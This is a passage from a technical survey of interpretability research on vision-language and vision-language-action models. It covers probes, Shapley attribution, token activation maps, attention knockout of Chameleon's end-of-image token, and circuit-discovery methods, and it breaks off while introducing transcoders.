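For art style and visual similarity, the model often fails to use information it has. Some of these cases are due to chance, because both tasks have two options and an uninformative test of the values would still be right half the time. Matching object parts has four options, and 12% is below the 25% expected from guessing. On this task, the values and the answers tend to fail on the same pictures, so the results give little evidence that the problem is how the language model uses the values.

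Some stored information reduces performance. Liu, Kamath and colleagues found image keys that hardly change from one picture to another. When they blocked the text's attention to these keys in the last ten layers, the score on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't there, rose from 78.1 to 81.2. Blocking such keys in early layers significantly reduced performance.

### Estimating the share of unused evidence

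*Encoded but Unused* estimates how many mistakes about colour, material and shape occur even though the language model's visual tokens contain the answer. Its probe applies the logit lens to the object's tokens and calculates the fraction of competing words that rank below the correct one. If "red" ranks above nine of ten other colours, the score is 0.9. A small classifier combines the scores from all layers. By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's mistakes and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's were failures to use available evidence.

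The study allows for errors by the probe. Let $M=1$ if the probe finds the evidence, and let $M_+$ and $M_-$ be its results after the researchers make the evidence clearer, for example by drawing a box around the object, or less clear, for example by blurring it. Among wrong answers, the true share $\mu$ of unused evidence then lies between

$$1-\frac{P(M=0)}{P(M_-=0)}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{P(M=1)}{P(M_+=1)}.$$

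Suppose the probe finds evidence in 80% of the mistakes, finds it in 90% after highlighting, and does not find it in 80% after blurring. The lower limit is then $1-0.20/0.80$, or 75%, and the upper limit is $0.80/0.90$, or 89%. The study's actual lower limits are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

These limits assume that the altered pictures represent well the cases where the evidence is present or absent. The probe also receives the object's location from human annotations, so a model that looks at the wrong object counts as failing to use the evidence it has. This is reasonable, but it covers more than models that find the right object and then ignore its colour.

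### Facts about a pictured entity

A model may recognise the subject of a picture and still fail to recall a fact about it. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) report that models recalled facts about half as well when they had to identify the subject from an image instead of text (*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*).

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, compared 14 models' answers about pictured entities with answers to equivalent text questions. They put the text questions to the model's original language model where a separate one existed. They first asked each model to name the entity and discarded the pictures it got wrong, so failure to recognise the entity can't explain the gap in accuracy between picture and text questions. The last column gives accuracy when they asked the model to reason in writing before answering.

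| Model | Entity named in text | Entity shown in picture | Picture, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 46% |

They explain the gap by timing. If LLaVA doesn't identify a glacier in a photograph until its middle layers, the early MLP blocks that could retrieve the glacier's country have already run. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) had proposed a similar explanation for text-only models that fail on two-step questions.

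Linear probes support this account. Probes at the question's positions could reliably identify the pictured object only from the middle-to-late layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE, but in every layer in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Early blocks also mattered in Gemma and Qwen, as in the text-only models, but not in the three LLaVA models, according to a gradient-based estimate.

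Basu and colleagues found strong effects in LLaVA's early MLP blocks, but they changed the words of the question, so the effects may only reflect restoring the question's reference to the picture. Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the visual tokens instead.

Venhoff and colleagues then took questions that only the original language models had answered correctly and copied those models' early MLP outputs for the entity's name into the LLaVA models. This repaired 35% of the failures on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions. The result makes late recognition a credible cause but leaves most of the failures unexplained. The inserted outputs may also contain the missing fact, in which case they could help even if LLaVA had failed for another reason.

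The benefit of written reasoning also fits this explanation, because naming the entity gives the early layers a text token to work with. That can't be the only benefit, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points although its initial gap was only 2 points.

Late recognition therefore explains LLaVA better than it explains Gemma or Qwen. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL avoids the problem through much longer multimodal training. *GraphSeer* (2026) reports that the newer and larger Qwen3.5-27B answers 6% and 11% of questions correctly from photographs on two test sets, compared with 8% and 14% when the question names the entity. Recognition failures may contribute to these gaps, because the model named the entity in only 35% and 47% of cases.

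### Information the next module cannot read

A successful probe doesn't prove that the next module could have used what the probe found. Let $Y$ be the mat's colour, $E$ the encoder's output, $C$ the connector's output and $V$ the language model's visual tokens at some layer. Since each is computed from the one before, the information about the colour can only stay the same or shrink:

$$I(Y;E)\ge I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;V).$$

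Probe scores can still rise along the way, as they did for counting in LLaVA-1.5-7B and for the stored values in LLaVA-OneVision. These scores measure how easily a particular probe can read the information, and the same vectors may be harder for a language model to read. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of Fu, Bonnen and colleagues' six tasks, but the model built on it was never the best.

Controls with shuffled labels test only whether the probe learned the task by itself, so they don't answer this objection. Better evidence comes from changing how the language model uses the same visual tokens. In *Encoded but Unused*, increasing attention to the relevant object corrected mistakes twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) used attention to select the relevant regions and highlighted them by masking, which improved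 LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training.

When such a change corrects an answer, the language model could evidently read the information in some form. For the remaining mistakes, the language model may not use the information because it can't read it, and an engineer could repair either the connector or the language model.

### Choosing which part to retrain

The results support different repairs for different mistakes:

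| Mistake | Models | Likely source | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong breed or species | LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Link between visual vectors and names | Train connector and language model on more labelled examples |
| Wrong match between marked points | Vicuna v1.5 with four encoders | Language model | Train the language model on the task |
| Wrong colour, material or shape | LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mostly use of visual tokens | Direct attention to the object |
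| Missing fact about a recognised entity | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Partly late recognition | Have the model name the entity first |
| Poor detail about 3D shape | Models that use CLIP | Encoder | Use a different encoder |

Retraining everything together may introduce new faults, as the comparison with the original SigLIP suggests. A correct answer doesn't prove that every module works well. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) weakened the visual representations in three CLIP-based models by restricting attention between their parts, and found that the language model could largely compensate. Installing a smaller language model might therefore expose an existing weakness in the encoder.

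The test also requires modules with clear boundaries, which models without a separate encoder lack. Even where it works, it doesn't identify the mechanism inside a module. If the failure is in the language model, its attention heads may attend to the wrong patches, or the heads may copy the right information but later MLP blocks fail to turn it into an answer. After Fu, Bonnen and colleagues trained the language model to match points, its attention to the marked points increased, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. That narrows the search to certain layers, but finding the responsible heads would require intervening on them.

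## The whole model and its design

A researcher can treat a complete model as one function that takes a picture and a question and returns an answer, even when the model has no separate modules to test. Dang and colleagues class this as work on architecture, together with designing models that are easier to understand. Elsewhere, "architecture level" often means comparing models of different designs to see whether the design changes how they work inside. These two kinds of study have little in common, because explaining a complete model's answer requires no knowledge of its parts, while comparing designs still requires experiments on tokens, heads and layers.

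### Dividing the credit between picture and text

The *Shapley value* is one way to measure how much of an answer comes from the picture and how much from the text. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the probability that the model assigns to its answer.

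Suppose we ask LLaVA what animal is on the mat and record the probability of "cat" for every combination of inputs. These numbers are invented:

| Input | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 |
| Picture only | 0.10 |
| Question only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The question alone gives 0.30 because cats often sit on mats. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which we could add the inputs. Added first, the picture raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.10. Added second, it raises it from 0.30 to 0.90. The two values are therefore

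$$\phi_{\text{picture}}=\tfrac12(0.10-0.02)+\tfrac12(0.90-0.30)=0.34,$$

$$\phi_{\text{question}}=\tfrac12(0.30-0.02)+\tfrac12(0.90-0.10)=0.54.$$

They add up to 0.88, which is the whole rise from 0.02 to 0.90. The question gets 61% of the credit, even though adding the picture to the question triples the probability. For $n$ inputs the formula is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big),$$

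where $S$ runs over all groups of inputs that leave out input $j$, and $v(S)$ is the output when the model receives only that group.

These values don't show whether the model combines its inputs. In the example, the picture alone adds 0.08 and the question alone adds 0.28. The other 0.52 appears only when the model has both, and the formula gives each input half of it. Two other models could also go from 0.02 to 0.90. The first reaches 0.46 with either input alone, so it adds two separate contributions. The second stays at 0.02 until it has both inputs. The formula gives each input 50% of the credit in both models, although only the second model needs to combine the picture with the question.

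*BalanceBenchmark* (2025) treats whole modalities as players in this way and uses the model's performance as $v$. In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) argue against using performance. Suppose a model correctly reports that a photo of a dog doesn't match a caption about a cat. If we delete the photo, the model will still report a mismatch, so its accuracy stays the same and the photo gets no credit. They therefore use the model's prediction as $v$, whether or not it is correct.

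They also treat every text token and image patch as a separate player, and then add up the absolute values for each modality:

$$\text{text share}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|}.$$

With absolute values, a patch that adds 0.3 and another that subtracts 0.3 together count as 0.6, although their net effect is zero. The share measures how much a modality changes the prediction, not how much it helps.

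An exact calculation would need a run for every subset of the inputs. With 40 tokens and patches, that is more than a trillion runs, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample 81 subsets at random. They also divide the picture into roughly as many patches as there are text tokens, so that neither modality gets a larger share just because it has more inputs. They remove a patch by setting its pixels to zero, so some of the measured effect may come from the black squares this leaves in the picture.

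### Text shares in older and newer models

Parcalabescu and Frank applied this measure to three vision-language models, CLIP, LXMERT and ALBEF, on the task of predicting whether a caption matched a photograph from COCO.

| Model | Where image and text meet | Text share, correct caption | Text share, wrong caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Only in the final comparison | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| LXMERT | In cross-attention layers | 35.5% | 62.8% |
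| ALBEF (four versions) | In a comparison and in later shared layers | 56.6–64.1% | 54.3–62.8% |

They attribute CLIP's balance to this late meeting of image and text. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in their training data and objectives. A wrong caption raised LXMERT's text share by 27 points, almost as much as the biggest difference between models on correct captions. The share therefore depends on the kind of example and isn't a fixed property of the design.

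The four versions of ALBEF are a cleaner comparison because they have the same design and differ in their fine-tuning. On VALSE, a benchmark of captions with one altered phrase, the average text share was 56.0% for the version fine-tuned to locate objects and 62.4% for the version fine-tuned to answer questions, so fine-tuning alone can change the share by about six points.

Generative models rely much more on text. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) extended the method to answers of several tokens by averaging the contributions across output tokens. They tested four 7-billion-parameter models. On a standard set of questions about photographs, text accounted for 85% of the contributions in mPLUG-Owl3, 87% in BakLLaVA, 89% in LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna and 97% in LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral.

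The task partly explains this, because no model can answer a question it hasn't received. LXMERT's accuracy on such questions fell from 72.5% to 31% without the picture and to 8% without the text. But LXMERT's text share on the same kind of question was only 51.5%, so the task can't fully explain it. Parcalabescu and Frank leave open whether the cause is the models' training and architecture or an excess of verbal clues in the questions. The language model seems to matter, since the two versions of LLaVA-NeXT differ only in their language model and are eight points apart. However, the results come from only 100 examples per dataset.

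The picture contributed more when the models explained their answers. The text share fell by 1 to 30 points, and fell further when the model reasoned before answering than when it justified an answer afterwards. For the three LLaVA-based models on VALSE, the inputs that contributed to the explanation tended to differ from those that had contributed to the answer, so a user may learn little from such an explanation about how the model arrived at its answer.

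### A map for each generated word

A text share gives no information about which part of the picture mattered. Heat maps are the usual tool for that, but most of the methods for making them come from models with a single output, such as image classifiers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, a paper from the ICCV 2025 conference, make a separate map for each word that an MLLM generates. They start from a simple map that gives visual position $j$ the value

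$$A_j^{w}=\max\big(0,\;x_j^{L}\cdot u_w\big)$$

for the word $w$. This is the logit lens applied to the visual tokens after the last layer.

Maps for different words in the same caption often look alike. When Qwen2-VL-2B described a table setting, the map for "fork" was also bright across much of the plate. Li, Wang and colleagues call this interference from "plate", a word the model had already written. To correct it, they:

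1. average the maps of all earlier words in the prompt and answer, giving more weight to words whose final vectors point towards the new word;
2. scale this average map $E$ to fit the new word's map as closely as possible, and subtract it;
3. smooth the result to remove isolated bright patches, and set negative values to zero.

The least-squares scale is $s=(A\cdot E)/(E\cdot E)$. Suppose the map for "fork", $A$, has the value 2 on the plate and 4 on the fork, and the average of the earlier maps, $E$, has 3 and 1. Then $s=(6+4)/(9+1)=1$, and subtracting $sE$ from $A$ leaves −1 on the plate and 3 on the fork. Setting the negative value to zero leaves only the fork bright.

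They scored the maps on COCO pictures by how well they overlapped with outlines of the objects named, and by how blank they were for function words such as "is" and "the". The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two. These are the results for Qwen2-VL-2B:

| Map | Overlap with objects | Blankness for function words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 8.2% | 92.9% | 15.1% |
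| Simple map | 21.2% | 51.9% | 30.1% |
| Token Activation Map | 27.4% | 68.4% | 39.1% |

Subtraction alone helped mainly with function words. It raised object overlap only to 22.4%, so the rest of that gain required the smoothing. The full method improved the combined score in all seven models, by 5.5 points (LLaVA-1.5-13B) to 11.0 points (Qwen2-VL-7B).

These scores are higher for maps that match what a person would expect, and Li, Wang and colleagues say that they measured plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model's computation. Forks usually lie next to plates, so the plate could have helped the model to write "fork". If it did, the subtraction would remove real evidence and the score would still go up.

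The term "interference" is also misleading, because the visual tokens can't receive information from the answer. The simple map for "fork" is the same whether or not the model has written "plate", so the overlap must come from the visual vectors and the output weights for the two words.

The vectors behind the map also cannot affect the answer, because no later layer uses the last layer's output at a visual position, and the model discards whatever word it would predict there. The map may still be a good guide to what the model recognised in each place, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

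### Building part of the explanation into the model

Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs for different combinations of inputs, so they can't show how the model computes those outputs, even with better sampling. Suppose one model passes all its information about a cat in an image through a single token, while another keeps it spread over 40 patches. If both assign the same probabilities for every combination of inputs, they get the same Shapley values, even though a developer would have to intervene in different places to change each model.

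*Concept bottleneck models* use one network to predict concepts that people chose in advance, such as "whiskers" or "long tail", and another to compute the answer from those predictions alone. A user can check the predictions, correct a wrong one and see whether the answer changes.

The design has two main drawbacks. Someone has to label every training picture for every concept, so 10,000 pictures and 100 concepts require a million labels. The model can also be less accurate, because it loses any information that isn't on the list of concepts. If two bird species have the same entries, the model can't distinguish them, however different they look. A longer list helps but requires more labels. Many such models also pass on a probability for each concept rather than a yes or no, and small differences in these probabilities can carry information that the concept's name doesn't describe.

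A fixed list of concepts suits bird identification better than it suits LLaVA, whose users may ask about anything in a picture. Dang and colleagues describe SpLiCE, a method that avoids the labelling by rewriting CLIP's vectors as combinations of a few named concepts. SpLiCE analyses vectors that CLIP has already produced, so it doesn't force CLIP to use those concepts.

### Where image and text meet

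To compare designs, it helps to know where each one allows information to pass from image to text.

| Design | Example | How the text receives the image |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and connector | LLaVA | Visual tokens join the text in one sequence, and text positions can attend to them in every layer |
| Cross-attention | OpenFlamingo | Added layers let text positions attend to image vectors outside the sequence |
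| Joint training from the start | Chameleon, Emu3 | One network processes image and text tokens and can generate both |

In a cross-attention layer, the queries come from the text, while the keys and values come from the image. With $y_j$ for the image vector at patch $j$, a head adds

$$a_i^{l,h}=\sum_j A_{ij}^{l,h}\,y_j\,W_V^{l,h}W_O^{l,h}$$

to text position $i$. This changes which experiments are possible. There are no visual tokens in the language model's sequence, so a researcher can't follow them from layer to layer with the logit lens. On the other hand, switching off a cross-attention layer stops all direct intake of the image at that depth and leaves attention between words alone.

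Different designs can still lead to similar mechanisms. Fu, Goldberg and colleagues found small groups of heads that carry relations such as "above" both in OpenFlamingo-4B and in Qwen3-VL-4B, which puts visual tokens in the sequence. This similarity is informative even though the models differ in many other ways. Those other differences would make it much harder to attribute a difference in mechanism to design.

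Chameleon and Emu3 are each a single transformer trained from scratch to predict both text and image tokens, without a pretrained language model or a CLIP-like encoder. The image tokens come from a VQ-GAN, a network that converts an image into a sequence of codes from a learned list, much as a tokenizer converts a sentence into tokens. These codes describe local visual detail and, unlike CLIP's vectors, have no built-in connection to words.

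### The narrow gate in Chameleon

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared these two models with four others: LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Pixtral-12B, Janus-1.3B and VILA-U. In Chameleon, image and text vectors stay almost at right angles to each other in every layer, with a median cosine similarity below 0.10. In LLaVA-OneVision, the similarity rises to about 0.5 in the late layers. These measurements don't show how information gets from the image to the text in Chameleon.

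Serra and colleagues traced most of it to the end-of-image token, a marker between the picture and the text that follows. Using pictures from 100 classes of animal, they compared the vectors at a given token to find each picture's 30 nearest neighbours, then measured the fraction that belonged to the same class. In Chameleon-7B, this fraction rose above 0.4 after the first few layers at the end-of-image token, but declined after layer 10 at the ordinary image tokens.

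Relying on attention weights alone would have misidentified the token that carries the animal's class in Chameleon-7B. In the middle and late layers, the last image token receives 66% to 86% of the attention that text positions give to the image, but its vectors contain almost no information about the class.

They then used attention knockout in two ways. First, they prevented the text from attending to the end-of-image token. Second, they blocked all the image tokens but left the end-of-image token available. The table shows agreement with human captions on COCO and accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs.

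| Model | Captions, intact | End token blocked | Image tokens blocked | Questions, intact | End token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Emu3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Janus-1.3B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
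| VILA-U | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

Blocking one token almost destroys Chameleon-7B's captions but makes no real difference to those of the last four models. Chameleon-34B's caption score falls similarly, from 0.47 to 0.01.

Some image information bypasses the end-of-image gate, though. Blocking the image tokens lowered Chameleon-7B's caption score by 44%, even though the end-of-image token was still available. Blocking only the last image token lowered the score from 0.48 to 0.32, so this token also matters, although Serra and colleagues conclude that no special token except the end-of-image token plays a significant role.

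Emu3 fits the pattern less well. When Serra and colleagues blocked the end-of-image token, its caption score roughly halved, but its accuracy on questions fell by only 16%, and blocking the image tokens did more harm. One possible reason is that the end-of-image token comes before the question, so its summary of the picture can't depend on what the user asks. That summary should be enough for most captions but may omit details that a particular question requires.

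The scores of 0.00 on questions need some caution, because a model with no access to the picture should still guess some answers correctly, as LXMERT did in 31% of cases and as Pixtral and VILA-U apparently do here. LLaVA-OneVision's and Janus's zeros suggest that blocking so much attention also disrupted their ability to answer at all. This concern doesn't apply to the caption results, because a model can't describe a picture it has no access to.

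Serra and colleagues used patching on pairs of pictures of different animals, such as a flamingo and a great grey owl, replacing the end-of-image vector from one picture with that from the other. From about a third of the way through the layers, this changed the predicted animal in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but it had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision. In Chameleon and Emu3, the end-of-image token therefore carries enough information to determine the animal's class, but the experiment didn't test other properties, such as number or position.

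### Which difference creates the gate

Serra and colleagues name three likely causes: training a model to generate images as well as text, training it from scratch, and using an image encoder that captures low-level detail. Their six models help separate some of these causes.

| Model | Generates images | Built on a pretrained language model | Image representation | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Yes | No | Low-level codes | Strong |
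| Emu3 | Yes | No | Low-level codes | Partial |
| Janus | Yes | Yes | Vectors from SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP | None |
| VILA-U | Yes | Yes | Codes that include CLIP-like features | None |
| LLaVA-OneVision | No | Yes | Vectors from SigLIP | None |
| Pixtral | No | Yes | Vectors from its own encoder | None |

Janus and VILA-U both generate images but didn't develop a gate, so generating images isn't enough to produce one. VILA-U also converts images into discrete codes, so those aren't enough either. The two models with a gate are the only ones trained from scratch and the only ones with low-level codes, so the comparison can't show which of these matters, or whether both do. Researchers could test this by training a model from scratch on CLIP-like vectors, or by adapting a pretrained language model to VQ-GAN codes. The models also differ in data and in size, which ranges from 1.3 billion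 parameters in Janus to 34 billion in the larger Chameleon.

In a further experiment, Serra and colleagues kept the architecture of Chameleon-7B and Emu3 unchanged but fine-tuned them on 15,000 examples while preventing the text from attending to the end-of-image token. The models then did nearly as well with the token blocked as with it available. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples did not remove their dependence on the token. The architecture therefore allows image information to reach the text by other routes, and the original training led the models to rely on the gate. This makes it hard to accept the paper's description of the gate as a "structural consequence" of the way these models combine image generation with low-level codes, except as a claim about what such training tends to produce.

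Someone editing or attacking Chameleon can change the animal in its answer by changing one vector, but in LLaVA-OneVision they would have to change many. Serra and colleagues suggest discarding the early image tokens to save memory. Judging by the knockout results, this would probably make Chameleon's captions worse, at least if the text loses access to those tokens in every layer.

### Models that control robots

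Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which control robots from camera images and written instructions, raise the same problem of comparing designs. Developers usually build them from a pretrained vision-language model, and some add an *action expert*, a separate transformer that gradually turns random numbers into a sequence of movements.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compares two vision-language-action models that connect their parts differently. In π0.5, the action expert shares attention with the vision-language model in every layer. In GR00T N1.7, the action module has 32 layers that alternate between self-attention and cross-attention, and by default attends to the words of the instruction only in every fourth layer. The study altered instructions in five ways, such as replacing a word with a synonym, reversing "left" and "right", or deleting the instruction.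 It then patched activations from the original run into the altered one to find where the wording affected the movements.

GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 both reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, but much less to rephrasing or to the name of an object that wasn't in the scene. This suggests that they often rely on the camera images to decide what to pick up. In GR00T N1.7, the effects appeared at regular intervals that matched the cross-attention layers, mainly early ones, while in π0.5 they appeared in the earliest layers and some later ones.

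The study treats the link to architecture as a hypothesis because the models also differ in other ways, including their underlying vision-language models. The regular spacing in GR00T N1.7 is still hard to explain otherwise, since the instruction's words can enter the action module directly only at those intervals. The design doesn't determine which of these layers matter most, which could easily depend on training.

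The interpretability method can also create apparent differences between designs. Attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of activation patching, closely matched the actual patching results in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. Someone comparing the two models using only the estimate might have mistaken its errors for a difference in how the models work.

Two models can also share much the same basic design but differ in training. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) compared π0, a predecessor of π0.5, with PaliGemma-3B, the vision-language model it was built from. They sampled ten MLP neurons per layer and used the logit lens to list the tokens that each neuron's output weights promote. These tokens had a recognisable theme for about as many neurons after robot training as before. Tokens that stand for movements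 appeared among the promoted tokens in every layer, most often in the last, but fewer than a quarter of the neurons had changed to promote them.

Häon and colleagues tested whether these word-like neurons affect movement by setting groups of 10 or 20 of them to a fixed value in OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, while it controlled a simulated robot arm. The arm moved 28% further on average when they activated neurons for "fast" than when they activated neurons for "slow", though the effect ranged from almost nothing to large across settings. Activating neurons for "up" in late layers alone raised the arm nearly as much as activating them in all layers, but activating them in early layers alone hardly raised it. OpenVLA's training rewarded only the correct movements, so the connection between the word "fast" and a longer movement probably builds on what the underlying language model had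 learned from text.

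## Circuits and methods that join several levels

When LLaVA answers "cat", an attention head may bring information from the picture to the question, and a neuron in a later layer may turn that information into a word. Ablating each can show that the answer depends on both, but not that the neuron depends on the head. A *circuit* includes that connection, since it consists of units and the links through which one unit's output affects another's.

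Suppose the logit of "cat" exceeds that of "dog" by 4, and removing either the head or the neuron alone reduces the difference to 1. If the head's information reaches the answer only through the neuron, removing both also leaves 1. If the two act independently, removing both subtracts 3 twice and leaves −2. The two cases have the same important units but different circuits.

Causal tracing finds individual components but doesn't by itself show how they connect, as Lin and colleagues pointed out in February 2025. Researchers had already extracted circuits for particular tasks from language models, but Lin and colleagues called doing this for multimodal models "still an open problem". One difficulty is that even the pairs of neurons at a single position are far too many to test one by one. Later work narrows the search, but some of it doesn't identify links.

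### The same task in pictures and in text

Vision-language models often do worse on a task when it is presented as an image rather than as text. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Same Task, Different Circuits* by comparing the circuits a model uses for the text and image versions of the same task. In the counting task, for example, the model receives either a list such as "book tree book cup" or an image of those objects, followed by almost the same question. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was with text than with images.

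| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 8.4 | −16.8 | 15.9 |
| Arithmetic | 31.6 | 3.0 | 11.5 |
| Colour of the nth object | 12.6 | −3.2 | 30.1 |
| Fact about a person or landmark | 5.4 | 38.4 | 14.2 |
| Mood of a scene | 4.8 | 28.6 | 6.1 |

Text has the advantage in 13 of the 15 cases. Both exceptions are in Pixtral.

The units in these circuits are attention heads and MLP neurons, each at one position in the prompt. To score them, Nikankin and colleagues paired every prompt with another that has a different answer. Patching each unit separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect from gradients:

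$$E_u=\left|(a'_u-a_u)\;\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_u}\bigg|_{\,e'+\frac ik(e-e')}\right|.$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the unit's activations on the two prompts, $e$ and $e'$ are the prompts' input vectors, and $D$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of the other prompt's answer. The sum averages the gradient over $k=5$ points on the path between the two inputs. If a unit's activation is 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the other, and the average gradient is −0.4, its score is 1.2.

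They then took a percentage of the highest-scoring units and tested whether these could do the task together. They ran the original prompt, but gave every other unit the activation it had on the paired prompt. The *faithfulness* of the selected set is

$$F=\frac{D_{\text{set}}-D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}}-D_{\text{none}}},$$

where $D_{\text{full}}$ comes from the intact model and $D_{\text{none}}$ from a run in which every unit has the other prompt's activation. If $D$ is 5 in the intact model, −5 with everything replaced and 3 with only the selected units intact, faithfulness is 8/10, or 80%. Nikankin and colleagues used the smallest set they found with more than 80%.

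This is a harder test than ablating units one at a time, because the selected units have to produce the answer while the rest of the model carries information that favours a different answer. But the procedure scores only units, not the links between them, so it produces a list of units that work as a group without showing how they work together.

The lists are also long. Averaged over the results for each task, they contain about 5% of a model's units for text and 13% for images, although the paper's prose gives 7% and 15%. Qwen2-VL-7B has roughly half a million MLP neurons at every position, so even a few per cent is many thousands. Some lists are probably longer than necessary, since the one for Pixtral's image-based factual questions contains 20% of the units and has a faithfulness of 94.6%, when only 80% was required.

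### Which parts the two circuits share

To compare the lists for text and images, Nikankin and colleagues took their Jaccard overlap $J$ and corrected it for the overlap $J_{\text{random}}$ between random lists of the same lengths:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{J-J_{\text{random}}}{1-J_{\text{random}}}.$$

If the two lists have an overlap of 0.24 and random lists have 0.05, the corrected figure is 0.20.

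The overlap averaged 18%, but it was close to zero at the positions of the picture or its replacement text, 12% at the question's positions and 38% at the last position. The low figure for the question is surprising, since its wording is almost identical in both versions. Even Gemma-3, which the paper describes as trained on images from the start, had largely separate lists.

Different units can still perform the same function, so the researchers also swapped parts of the lists. When they tested the list for text, for example, they replaced its units at the question's positions with the units selected for images. Faithfulness remained high, as it did when they swapped the units at the last position. The model therefore has more than one set of units that can process the question, and a task may not have a single circuit.

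Swapping the units that process the picture with those that process its text equivalent reduced faithfulness to the level of random units. This shows only that the units aren't interchangeable, although Nikankin and colleagues conclude that they have completely different functions. One neuron could detect cats in visual tokens and another the word "cat", and neither would work on the other's input even though they play the same role.

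### Moving later activations to earlier layers

Because the main difference was in how the models process the picture, Nikankin and colleagues compared the visual tokens with the tokens of the matching text at each layer. The two grew more similar with depth, but by the layers where the similarity was high, most of the relevant information from the picture had already moved to the question's positions. The researchers suspected that the visual tokens become easy to use too late.

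They tested this with *back-patching*. They ran the model once and recorded the visual tokens' vectors in a later layer, then ran it again with those vectors inserted in an earlier layer. Accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.2% in Qwen2-VL-7B, from 62.2% to 66.2% in Pixtral and from 65.7% to 70.3% in Gemma-3.

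Pixtral's 17.8-point gain on the mood task raises the overall average, and the other 14 cases gained about 3.7 points on average. The researchers also tried many combinations of layers for each model and task and reported the best one, which exaggerates the gain if they chose and tested the combination on the same questions.

Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, because the visual tokens pass through some layers twice. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text versions too, which can't benefit from becoming more like text. The gain was smaller than for images in about 79% of cases, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Repeating the back-patching usually brought accuracy back down, perhaps because the vectors became too different from what the earlier layers had received in training.

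It is less clear that similarity to text makes the later vectors useful. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the best source for both arithmetic and factual questions was layer 11 of 28, which isn't late. The comparison also matched visual and text tokens at the same layer, so it would miss the resemblance that Krojer and colleagues found between early visual tokens and the vectors that words have several layers later.

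Gains were smallest on factual questions, between 0.3 and 2.4 points. For Gemma-3-12B, this fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that the model can identify a pictured entity from its early layers on, so back-patching can do little to make that information available earlier.

*Counting Circuits* (2026) also traces a task through token positions and layers before looking for attention heads. Using pairs of pictures of black dots, it found that the image tokens carry the count until about layer 15. The logit lens showed the correct number as the most probable token only in layers 27 and 28.

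### Transcoders and attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* comes closer to the full definition of a circuit because its method calculates the links. The study used Gemma-3-4B-it, whose language model has 34 layers and receives 256 visual tokens per image. The nodes of its circuits are features learned by *transcoders*.

A transcoder has nearly the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input $x$ of an MLP block and predicts the block's output instead of rebuilding $x$:

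$$z=\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \text{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

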